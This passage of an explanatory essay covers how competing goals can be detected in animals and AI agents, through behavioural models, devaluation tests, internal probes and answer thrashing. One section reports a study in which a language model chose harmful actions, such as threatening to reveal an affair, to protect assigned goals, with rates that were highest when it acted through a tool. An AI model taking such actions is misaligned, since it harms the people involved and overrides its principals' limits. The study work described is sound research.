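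Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one much better than its needs did. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. Even when the other need was much greater, they generally did so more than 80% of the time.

Richman and colleagues then recorded hundreds of neurons at once in each of seven mice, using four probes that passed through many parts of the brain. They examined the second before each smell, when the mouse couldn't know which smell was coming or when. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the next choice, and together the recorded neurons predicted it with high accuracy. The prediction worked equally well after unrewarded trials, so this activity was not just an after-effect of the last reward. The mice's small movements also predicted the choice, but less well.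 The neural prediction became less accurate just before a switch.

To test cause and effect, the researchers used *optogenetics*, which activates chosen neurons with light. They activated thirst-producing neurons for ten seconds in mice that were only hungry. The mice switched from food to water only some of the time, and the water choices continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In another test, the mice had no spouts or smells to choose between. The light still moved brain activity towards the pattern that normally came before water choices, again only some of the time, and the effect faded slowly. This is good evidence that thirst acts on a lasting internal state and not directly on the choice, although each test used only two mice.

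### A goal state on a landscape

Richman and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the brain's goal state moves like a ball over a landscape. The landscape has one well for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well, and each well gets shallower as the mouse eats or drinks. At every moment,

change in position = −(*a* × slope) + (*b* × random push),

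where *a* and *b* set the strength of the landscape and of the noise. The ball's position when a reward becomes available determines the choice. Most random pushes leave the ball in the same well, so the mouse repeats itself. Occasionally several pushes carry the ball over the ridge, and it rolls quickly into the other well.

With three numbers fitted to the mice's choices, simulations reproduced the run lengths and the effects of need. The model also makes the less obvious prediction that a mouse that has to wait longer should be more likely to switch, because the ball keeps moving between choices. The data matched this prediction.

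On this account, an equally hungry and thirsty animal doesn't get stuck between food and water like Buridan's ass, because it usually has a goal before anyone offers it a choice. The account also has no separate arbitrator that decides when to switch goals. Switches driven by noise fitted the recordings better than switches forced from outside. No single region appeared to control the switches, but the probes reached only a small fraction of the brain and could have missed one.

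### Why random switching can serve both needs

Suppose a mouse has an 8% chance of switching after each choice, whether it has just chosen food or water. In the long run, half its choices will be food. If it becomes thirstier, it might switch away from food 12% of the time and from water 6% of the time, so two thirds of its choices will be water. The mix of food and water follows the mouse's needs, although it never compares hunger with thirst when it chooses.

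Persistence also helps when switching takes effort. The corridor agent needs 20 steps to cross from food to water. If it had a 50% chance of changing its goal at every step, it would make the crossing without interruption about once in a million attempts. With a 2% chance, it would do so 67% of the time. If it could never change its goal, it would stay beside the food and go thirsty. Richman and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in their model, where too much noise makes the goal unstable and too little keeps the animal stuck.

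An agent can therefore switch often without malfunctioning. Counting switches is less informative than checking whether the agent reaches both outcomes and whether its choices shift when one need grows. The corridor agent that changes direction every eight steps fails the first check because it never reaches food or water. An agent that passes both checks might still have one controller, since an agent whose only goal was to stay alive would also eat for a while and then drink.

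### Finding hidden strategies in a list of choices

Neuroscientists can look for switches even without brain recordings. They often use a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that the animal is always in one of several states the observer can't see. Each state has its own rule for choosing, and a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other between trials.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, applied such a model to 37 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to indicate the correct side. Mice make mistakes in such tasks even when the pattern is easy to see. The traditional explanation is that their attention lapses at random, independently on each trial.

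In the hidden-state model, the probability of choosing right is determined by a weighted sum of four inputs: the current pattern, a constant preference for one side, the mouse's last choice and the side of the last pattern. Each state has its own weights. Most of the mice had an "engaged" state, in which the pattern largely determined the choice, and two states biased to the left or right. The median stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in the biased ones. If mice lapsed independently on 20% of trials, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average. One mouse chose correctly on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and about 60% when biased.

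Ashwood and colleagues tested whether their model's separate states were just a gradual change cut into pieces. They compared it with a model whose weights drift slowly, and the three-state model predicted new choices better for all 37 mice. The number of states is less certain, because models with four or five states predicted slightly better. The researchers kept three because they were easier to interpret, so the number of states in a fitted model does not measure the number of controllers.

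The states aren't necessarily different goals either, since every mouse was working for water throughout. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice ranging from drowsy to highly aroused also switched between performance states, and that their arousal and movements predicted which state they were in.

### Mixtures of strategies that change over time

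In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024) combined hidden states with complete learning strategies, which they call agents. The usual mixture, as in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, adds up the strategies' weighted values for each choice, and a higher total makes that choice more likely. Many modular agents add up values in the same way. In Venditto and colleagues' version, the weights depend on the hidden state.

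The researchers simulated a subject that mostly planned in one state, mostly repeated its actions in another and mostly favoured one side in a third. When they fitted a model with fixed weights, the subject wrongly appeared to mix all three strategies at once. A model with hidden states recovered the three strategies. So an agent whose controllers take turns can look like one that blends them if the observer fits a single set of weights.

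Venditto and colleagues then fitted the model to the behaviour of 20 rats in a version of the two-step task. The rats tended to start a session by exploring, preferring outcomes they hadn't visited recently. They then relied more on planning towards reward, whose typical weight rose from 0.78 to 1.47, and finally became less engaged. The researchers found no sign that the planner traded control with a model-free learner that responds to reward, although they had expected this.

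Using three states improved the model's fit only slightly, raising a standard measure of the probability it gave to the rats' actual choices by about 1.2 percentage points. The states also predicted the rats' response times and brain activity, which is better evidence that the states are real because the researchers hadn't used those data to fit the model.

### Fitting a hidden-state model to an AI agent's log

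An analyst could apply the same method to a log of an AI agent's actions. Suppose the corridor agent makes thousands of choices between food and water from different starting squares. For each choice, the log should include the distance to both targets, the agent's current needs and its previous choice. The analyst would then fit models with one, two and more states to part of the log and compare how well they predict the rest.

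To fit the rules, the computer first uses its current guess at them to work out how likely each state was at every choice. It then adjusts the rules to fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

To see how the first step works, suppose the current guess has a food state, in which the agent chooses food 90% of the time, and a water state, in which it does so 10% of the time. The agent has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one choice to the next, and both states are equally likely at the start. The log begins with food, food, water, water:

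| Choice | Probability of the food state, from choices so far |
| --- | --- |
| Food | 90% |
| Food | 98% |
| Water | 61% |
| Water | 14% |

One water choice isn't enough to show a switch, because the food state also occasionally produces water choices. The computer then works backwards through the log and lowers the probability that the agent was still in the food state at the third choice from 61% to 20%, because another water choice followed.

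Small improvements in prediction add up over a long log. If a two-state model predicts new choices better than a one-state model by 0.1 bits per choice, 200 new choices are 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable under the two-state model. However, that would reject only the particular one-state model tested. If the log left out thirst, a single-goal agent that drank whenever it was thirsty would appear to have two states. The analyst should also simulate single-controller agents and check how often the method wrongly finds two states in their logs.

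Language models need a further check because their input includes a record of their own earlier actions. A model might keep choosing food only because that record already contains many food choices. An experimenter can test this by copying the agent partway through a run of food choices and replacing the recent ones in the copy's record with water choices. If the copy then chooses water, the record was maintaining the run.

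Even a reliable switch between states may be a change of method or a lapse. If the agent has changed goals, the weight it gives to food and water should differ between the states. If only its accuracy in reaching its target differs, the states are more like the mice's engaged and biased states. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* extends this approach to the causes of switching, which could help show whether an AI agent changes state in response to its needs or to irrelevant details.

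### Testing an AI agent with a worthless reward

Hidden-state models describe when choices change, but testing whether an action persists after its outcome loses value requires a separate experiment. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action may come from a plan, a habit or both, which is why researchers use outcome devaluation to distinguish plans from habits.

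Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents but have not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. As in the animal experiments, the final test would give no feedback.

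In the corridor, an experimenter could make food worthless for half the copies of the agent and water worthless for the other half. If the first group then chooses food 30% of the time and the second chooses it 80% of the time, the agent takes the change into account. If both groups choose food 60% of the time, the agent ignores it.

Schulz and Scheuber designed the experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. In one study, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes that they had been told were worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Their planning might be weak, or their habits might be too strong. For a machine, the two explanations make different predictions:

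| Test | Weak planning | Strong habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare brief and long training | Similar persistence after both | Persistence only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
| Disable the direct link from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops |

Disabling the link is the most informative test, but it requires an agent whose planning and habit components can be told apart.

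A language model might also imitate a habit, because its training text describes how people with habits behave. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained agent with a *told copy*, which reads a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If the told copy persists in the behaviour too, the experiment can't show whether the trained agent learned a habit or is continuing the text. They reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none of those that used a machine trained on text ruled out imitation with a test.

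Related experiments have changed an agent's instructions instead of the value of its reward. *Technical Report* (2025) describes language model agents that managed a portfolio of shares, with goals such as low emissions or high profits. Some runs switched the agents' goal, and the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was. When the switch alone had made an agent's stated goal drift, the agent almost always described a mixture of the two goals. This suggests that an old goal can partly persist after a switch. But a statement is weaker evidence than an action, and a mixture could be a single ranking that values both outcomes.

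If an agent keeps going to the food in a devaluation test, the experimenter could block its usual route. An agent acting only from habit would keep walking into the barrier, while one that finds another way to the worthless food probably still wants it.

### When a goal requires harm

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) directly tested one open language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for the remaining sign, a choice that reverses with context. They gave the model situations in which it must either do something harmful or lose a goal. For example, it might have to threaten to reveal someone's affair to stop a hospital from closing. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 of these conflicts.

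In the simplest version, the model answered with one of two tokens, one for the harmful action and the other for refusal. The researchers measured its preference by the *margin*, *d*, the score for the harmful option minus the score for refusal. The probability of choosing the harmful option is then 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). They averaged over different wordings and both orders of the options.

They also asked the model which of two lost goals was worse and which of two harms was more severe. One scale of importance correctly ordered 99% of the pairs of goals, and one scale of severity ordered 98% of the pairs of harms. They then predicted the margin for each conflict with a simple sum:

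*d* ≈ constant + (weight × importance of the goal) − (weight × severity of the harm).

This explained 56% of the variation among conflicts the researchers had left out of the fit. Goals alone explained 23% and harms alone 30%. When the researchers fitted a separate number for each goal and each harm, but still only added them, the figure rose to 81%. So the model's choices in this format were mostly consistent with a stable trade-off, in which a goal's effect depended little on which harm accompanied it.

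Jaipersaud and Creager then presented 94 of the conflicts in other ways:

| Presentation | Responses that chose harm |
| --- | --- |
| Fictional scenario, single-token answer | 37.5% |
| Same scenario, answer in free text | 47.8% |
| Same scenario, answer by using a software tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox with the facts visible, but the model must work out the option | 25.4% |
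| Mailbox in which the model must also find the facts | 2.8% |

The last figure looks like a strong preference for refusal, but 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Among the rest, roughly one in six ended in harm. The researchers therefore write the rate of harm as

P(harm) = P(harm or refusal) × P(harm, given harm or refusal).

The model's frequent failure to find the facts or work out what it could do is a simpler explanation for the unresolved runs than paralysis between two goals. The difference between the free-text and tool results has another cause. With the tool, the share of responses that reached either outcome fell slightly, from 92% to 87%, but the harmful share of those responses rose from 52% to 85%.

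Adding a fictional scenario to the single-token version lowered the margin by a fairly constant amount. The fitted relationship was

new margin = −7.53 + 1.10 × old margin.

With an old margin of 5, the model would choose harm 99% of the time. The new margin would be −2.03, at which it would choose harm 12% of the time, so the point at which it was willing to cause harm moved a long way. The order of the conflicts changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions, where 1 would mean an identical order. The model still tended to treat the same conflicts as stronger or weaker cases for harm, and in that sense its priorities were fairly stable.

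Such a shift could come from two controllers whose weights change with context, or from one controller with a general tendency to refuse that gets stronger in fictional scenarios. The added story may also change how the model interprets the outcomes, in which case it isn't choosing between exactly the same things. These results come from one model, so others may respond differently to the presentation.

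Jaipersaud and Creager also found that a written choice strongly affected the model's next action. They inserted either the harmful answer or the refusal into the text as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% of the time after the refusal, with little variation between conflicts. A language model can therefore act on a choice it would rarely have made itself, just because that choice is already in its text.

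## Can conflict be detected inside the network?

Two agents can behave identically even though only one of them contains a conflict. For example, one corridor agent might have only a food learner, while another adds up the values of a food learner and a water learner. If both start on square 8, both walk left to the food, the second because its totals on that square are 0.66 for left and 0.63 for right. If someone then removes the food, the second agent turns round and heads for the water, while the first has nothing left to seek. An observer who could read the water learner's values would know before the food was removed that the second agent had another active option, valued almost as highly.

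In a network trained as a whole, no part is labelled as the water learner. The work on value neurons and layer-wise policies also showed that a quantity can be read from a network that doesn't use it. A convincing test therefore has to read the losing option and then change it to see whether the network uses it.

### A score for conflict between two answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly two rival answers are present in a language model while it reasons. In a typical question, they told the model that the capital of France is New York and then asked it for the capital. The model wrote some reasoning and then a final answer. The researchers call "Paris" and "New York" competing *beliefs*, meaning internal representations that guide the response, whether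 or not the model treats them as true.

To read a belief, the researchers copy the residual stream from one layer at one token. They then run the same model on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the copied numbers in place of the "x". If the model then mentions Paris, "Paris" counts as present in that layer. A belief's *dominance* at a token is the share of the examined layers in which it is present. In Llama 3.3 70B the researchers examined 20 layers, so a belief present in 16 of them has a dominance of 0.8.

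For two beliefs with dominances *d*₁ and *d*₂, the conflict score is

conflict = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × (1 − |*d*₁ − *d*₂|).

The score is high only if both beliefs are strong and similar in strength. Dominances of 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.018. Two weak beliefs score low even when they are evenly matched, so dominances of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.04. The researchers averaged the score over all the tokens of the reasoning.

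They then gave Llama 300 questions with an instruction about what to do in case of conflict. One version told the model to trust the user, and the other told it to trust its own knowledge. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's false claim in the third of cases with the least conflict and the third with the most:

| Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
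| Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

The model followed either instruction more often when the conflict score was high. Part of the reason may be that Llama usually gives the answer it learned in training. A low score may then just mean that "New York" had little effect inside the network, and a high score that it had more. This would explain the first row but not the second, where a stronger effect from "New York" went with fewer false answers. However, they fell only from 11 cases in 100 to 7.

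Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also increased the conflict directly. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and added a small amount of both beliefs to its internal activity. The answer flipped to the false one in 10.3% of cases under the instruction to trust the user, and in 1.4% under the instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. They conclude that the model may track its own conflict and use it to decide when to defer to the instruction. But the correct answer may have started with a smaller lead under the instruction to trust the user. If "Paris" led by 1 point under that instruction and by 4 points under the other, a disturbance that moved the scores by 1.5 points would flip only the first answer, even if the model did not monitor conflict at all. Comparing questions with equal leads would be more convincing.

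The evidence that beliefs affect answers is stronger. When the researchers amplified the losing belief in Llama, the final answer flipped in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for random noise of the same size and 6.5% for an unrelated representation. The amplification might have changed the answer by changing the written reasoning, so they repeated the experiment while forcing the model to reproduce its original text. The answer still flipped in 19% of cases, so it depends partly on internal activity that the text doesn't show. Measuring the losing belief's influence at its natural strength would require removing it instead of amplifying it.

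This method would be harder to apply to goals. In a second task, the model had to decide whether a pronoun referred to, say, a bee or a flower. The researchers didn't use the conflict score there because the two candidates' representations were too entangled, so the score would have measured how closely related they were. "Help the user" and "please the user" might raise the same problem. The method also detects only what the model can put into words.

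Asking a model about its beliefs is not yet a good substitute for examining its internals. Given 30 labelled examples, Llama and Gemma were asked to rate the dominance of one of their own beliefs as low, medium or high. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Conflict in the input and conflict in the model

A model's input can involve a contradiction that never affects its reasoning. For example, a photograph of a blue banana contradicts what a model has learned about bananas, but the model may just describe the photograph. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective conflict from effective conflict. An *objective conflict* is a contradiction within the input, or between the input and the model's knowledge. An *effective conflict* occurs when, at a particular step of its reasoning,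 the model relies on facts that can't both be true.

The experiment used three models that accept images and text. Each question had one built-in contradiction, between image and text, image and knowledge, or text and knowledge. Among more than 7,500 chains of thought, 78% to 90% contained an effective conflict, depending on the model. For contradictions between image and knowledge, the figure was as low as 60% in one model. Only about 4% to 7% of tokens in these chains of thought belonged to passages with an effective conflict.

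The researchers trained a probe to tell from the network's activity at each token whether a conflict was active and, if so, which kind. It correctly identified 88.7% of the tokens without conflict but missed 46.6% of those with it. In a text of 1,000 tokens where 50 involve conflict, the probe would find 27 of the 50 and raise about 107 false alarms, so about four out of five alarms would be wrong.

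Results were much better when the researchers scored each whole passage by the probe's highest reading in it. A simple linear probe then ranked a passage of the right kind above one of another kind 93% to 99% of the time. The signal was clearest in the middle to late layers, roughly layers 15 to 22 in the two smaller models.

These figures are weaker evidence about hidden conflict than they appear. To train the probe, Tang and colleagues had another language model mark where the written reasoning showed a conflict. The probe therefore learned to recognise the internal activity that accompanies written conflict, and it might miss conflict that is never written down. Each question contained only one kind of contradiction, so the probe may also have learned to recognise kinds of question.

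*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies competition between answers in models that reason through internal steps instead of words. Decoding each step shows which answer the model prefers at that point. At first no option is ahead. Then one takes the lead, typically a wrong option that resembles the wording of the question. The model either settles on it or switches to another, and 52% of these switches led to the correct answer. When the question had no correct option, the model stayed uncertain. So a network can hold and abandon an alternative without writing anything about it. But a single controller searching through the options would also produce this pattern, as the Sokoban network did when it erased a blocked route.

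Tang and colleagues also tried to control which source a model relied on. They could usually push it further towards the source that the test treated as reliable, but pushing it towards the other source mostly failed or made its answers worse. They think the models have a built-in tendency to favour some sources over others. A search for a second controller will probably give similar results, because an experimenter may be unable to make the weaker controller win even if it has its own circuit.

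### Maps, plans and a useless key

A wrong action can suggest conflict when the agent is only mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate conflict from such mistakes in their language model agent, which moves through a grid. In one set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a key on it that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without the key. The researchers suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association from training, since keys in games usually mean progress.

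A probe was used to study how the agent represented the grid. It was trained on the agent's activity just before the agent began to reason. Given the coordinates of a square, it predicted whether the square was open or held a wall, the goal or the agent. Its predictions for every square formed a map, which was right for about 70% of squares and placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average.

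The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the map. Many of the agent's apparent lapses may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid.

The second figure needs a comparison, though, because even a map decoded from a different grid would make many wrong moves look right. If the goal lies up and to the left in an open grid, for example, two of the four possible moves are optimal. In mazes without loops, where only one route leads to the goal, the figure fell to 37.4%. The real grid predicted about 87% of the agent's moves, more than the decoded map did, so the probe missed some of the information the agent used.

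Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time from activity after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activity before it. The earlier activity was better for predicting longer plans, although the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The decoded map's accuracy also fell after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. A conflict over where to go might also be easier to detect before the model reasons than just before it acts.

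Changing the agent's behaviour was harder than decoding its map. Replacing the activity of a single layer at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the action. So the evidence that the language model uses the decoded map is mostly correlational. In the maze network, by contrast, editing a single number in one channel could redirect the mouse.

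The map probe had no category for keys, so it can't show why the agent goes to them. Adding one would help. If the map showed the goal where the key is, the agent would be confused about the grid. If it showed the key and the goal in the right places but the agent still went out of its way for the key, a second goal would be more likely.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an unusually visible case of two processes favouring different answers. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. In one example, it repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, which is correct, but kept writing 48. It remarked, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It finally derived 24 again, then gave 48 as its answer.

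The cause was an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem listed 48, so training had rewarded 48 more than 24. Anthropic examined the transcript with an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph traced the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem, the oracle described a classic geometry question whose "standard answer is 48".

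The wrong answer was therefore available before any calculation began. One process retrieved a memorised answer and another worked the answer out, much like the overtrained rat's stored value and its planner. The two processes disagree, which meets the first condition of the working test for separate controllers. Researchers could check the second condition by switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model answers 24, then disrupting the calculation to see whether it writes 48 without correcting itself. The two processes needn't have different goals, because both produce an answer to the same question.

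The text itself may have kept the conflict going. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct working that ended in a wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer in 63% of trials and gave the right one in 28%. When the final line was missing, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 6% when they saw only the question. So they could often use the working but tended to copy a stated answer. Once "48" appears in the text, copying could produce it again even if the memorised answer no longer had an influence. Deleting every earlier "48" and letting the model continue would separate the effect of copying from that of the memorised answer.

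A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning when a user questions it. In an example from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a model was asked "Are you sure?" and its reasoning again arrived at option C, but it answered D. The paper records separately whether the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Comparing the two is an easy way to find cases worth examining internally, although both records come from the model's text.

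Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revises the company's earlier explanation of thrashing, saying that wrong answer keys are not always the cause. Mythos Preview also thrashed over things like variable names in code, which suggests that any memorised sequence can have this effect. Some cases therefore look more like slips of the tongue than like a habit built by reward. Thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6.

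Emotion-related features can change during such conflicts, but at least one would make a poor alarm for them. Averaged over 40 examples from Mythos Preview, representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word and returned to normal once it recovered. But a panic feature in Opus 4.6 was also active in many long chains of thought with no sign of distress. It appeared in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, while the figures for Mythos Preview imply that Opus 4.6 thrashed in only about 0.03% of transcripts, so nearly all of the feature's alarms for thrashing would be false.

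Milder conflicts of this kind may be common. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often start to overthink when their first, intuitive answer conflicts with their later reasoning. It also cites evidence that models have internal signals of whether they are right but don't reliably use them to stop reasoning.

### Do goals leave a trace in a network?

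*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to the idea of reading goals from a network. Two networks can seek the same outcome through different mechanisms, and a single network can have several mechanisms for one outcome. There may therefore be no internal pattern that means "seeks cheese" wherever it occurs.

The paper supports this with an experiment in which the researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. The researchers concede that the limits of their classifiers may be responsible, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

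The best reply is that raw weights are a poor guide to what a network does. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same results as weights of 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. A classifier that compares the weights one by one would treat these as three different networks, although they do the same thing. Anyone could identify the task by running each network on a few examples. The studies of conflict above similarly record a network's activity on known inputs. They also look for a signal within one network, so it doesn't matter if another network represents the same outcome differently. For instance, edits to the cheese channels in the maze network count as evidence even if no other network has such channels.

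Two parts of the objection are harder to answer. One is that a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for anything yellow. Its network would then contain a circuit for yellow things, but studying that circuit would not show whether the mouse "really" wants cheese. An experimenter could settle this in practice by offering the mouse white cheese and a yellow toy, but would have to think of that comparison first.

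An agent may also reach an outcome without representing it. The paper cites research in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task, and argues that the mice didn't need an explicit representation of the goal. A probe for "food" could find nothing in an agent that reliably reaches food. It is safer to identify a controller by its effect on choices than by looking for a signal that represents its goal.

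### A test for separate controllers

Suppose someone has trained the corridor agent as a single network, and we want to know whether it has separate controllers for food and water. A test could have four steps:

1. Find situations in which the two candidates would choose different actions. Also collect situations with only food or only water, and keep some of each for the final check.
2. Train a probe for each candidate on the situations with a single target, then read both probes when food and water are both available. Repeat this after the agent has eaten. A signal that drives the agent towards food should weaken, but one that merely registers food should not.
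3. Suppress each candidate in turn, at several strengths, and make random changes of the same size for comparison. Check that the agent still registers where the food and water are, because a mouse that can't detect cheese also stops going for it.
4. Compare the agent's choices with predictions written down beforehand.

With a language model, the readings should be taken before either option appears in its written reasoning. Otherwise the probes may only detect what the model has just written.

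The predictions can be exact. Suppose that, when only food is available, the agent goes to it 88% of the time, and that the figure for water is 76%. If the probability of each direction is proportional to *e* raised to its score, the food circuit adds 2 to the score for left and the water circuit adds 1.15 to the score for right. If the circuits are separate and the network adds their outputs, the agent should behave like this:

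| Change to the network | Goes to food, both available | Goes to food, only food available | Goes to water, only water available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Halve the food circuit | 46% | 73% | 76% |
| Remove the food circuit | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Remove the water circuit | 88% | 88% | 50% |

The figures that stay the same matter as much as those that change, because together they would show a double dissociation. The maze experiments only half achieved this.

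Even this pattern wouldn't rule out a single controller with two inputs, like the shared valuation in Byrnes's account. An experimenter could check by disabling any later stage that combines the two signals. If each circuit can still steer the agent by itself, each counts as a controller. If the agent can still move and register both targets but can no longer pursue either, the circuits were probably inputs to one controller.

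Some results earlier in the test would count against separate controllers. The clearest would be if every change that weakens the pursuit of food also weakens the pursuit of water by a similar amount, while random changes of the same size do not. Another would be if both probes gave clear readings but suppressing either signal didn't affect any choice, though the experimenter should then check for backup circuits before concluding that the network doesn't use the signals.

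Failing to find separate controllers means little if the test would miss them even when they exist. Saha and colleagues found separable functions in one type of network only after learning a new set of internal coordinates. The experimenter should train a second network of the same type as the agent's to contain two known controllers. Someone who doesn't know where those controllers are should then run the same test on it. If the test finds them but finds only shared effects in the original agent, the agent probably uses one controller for both food and water.
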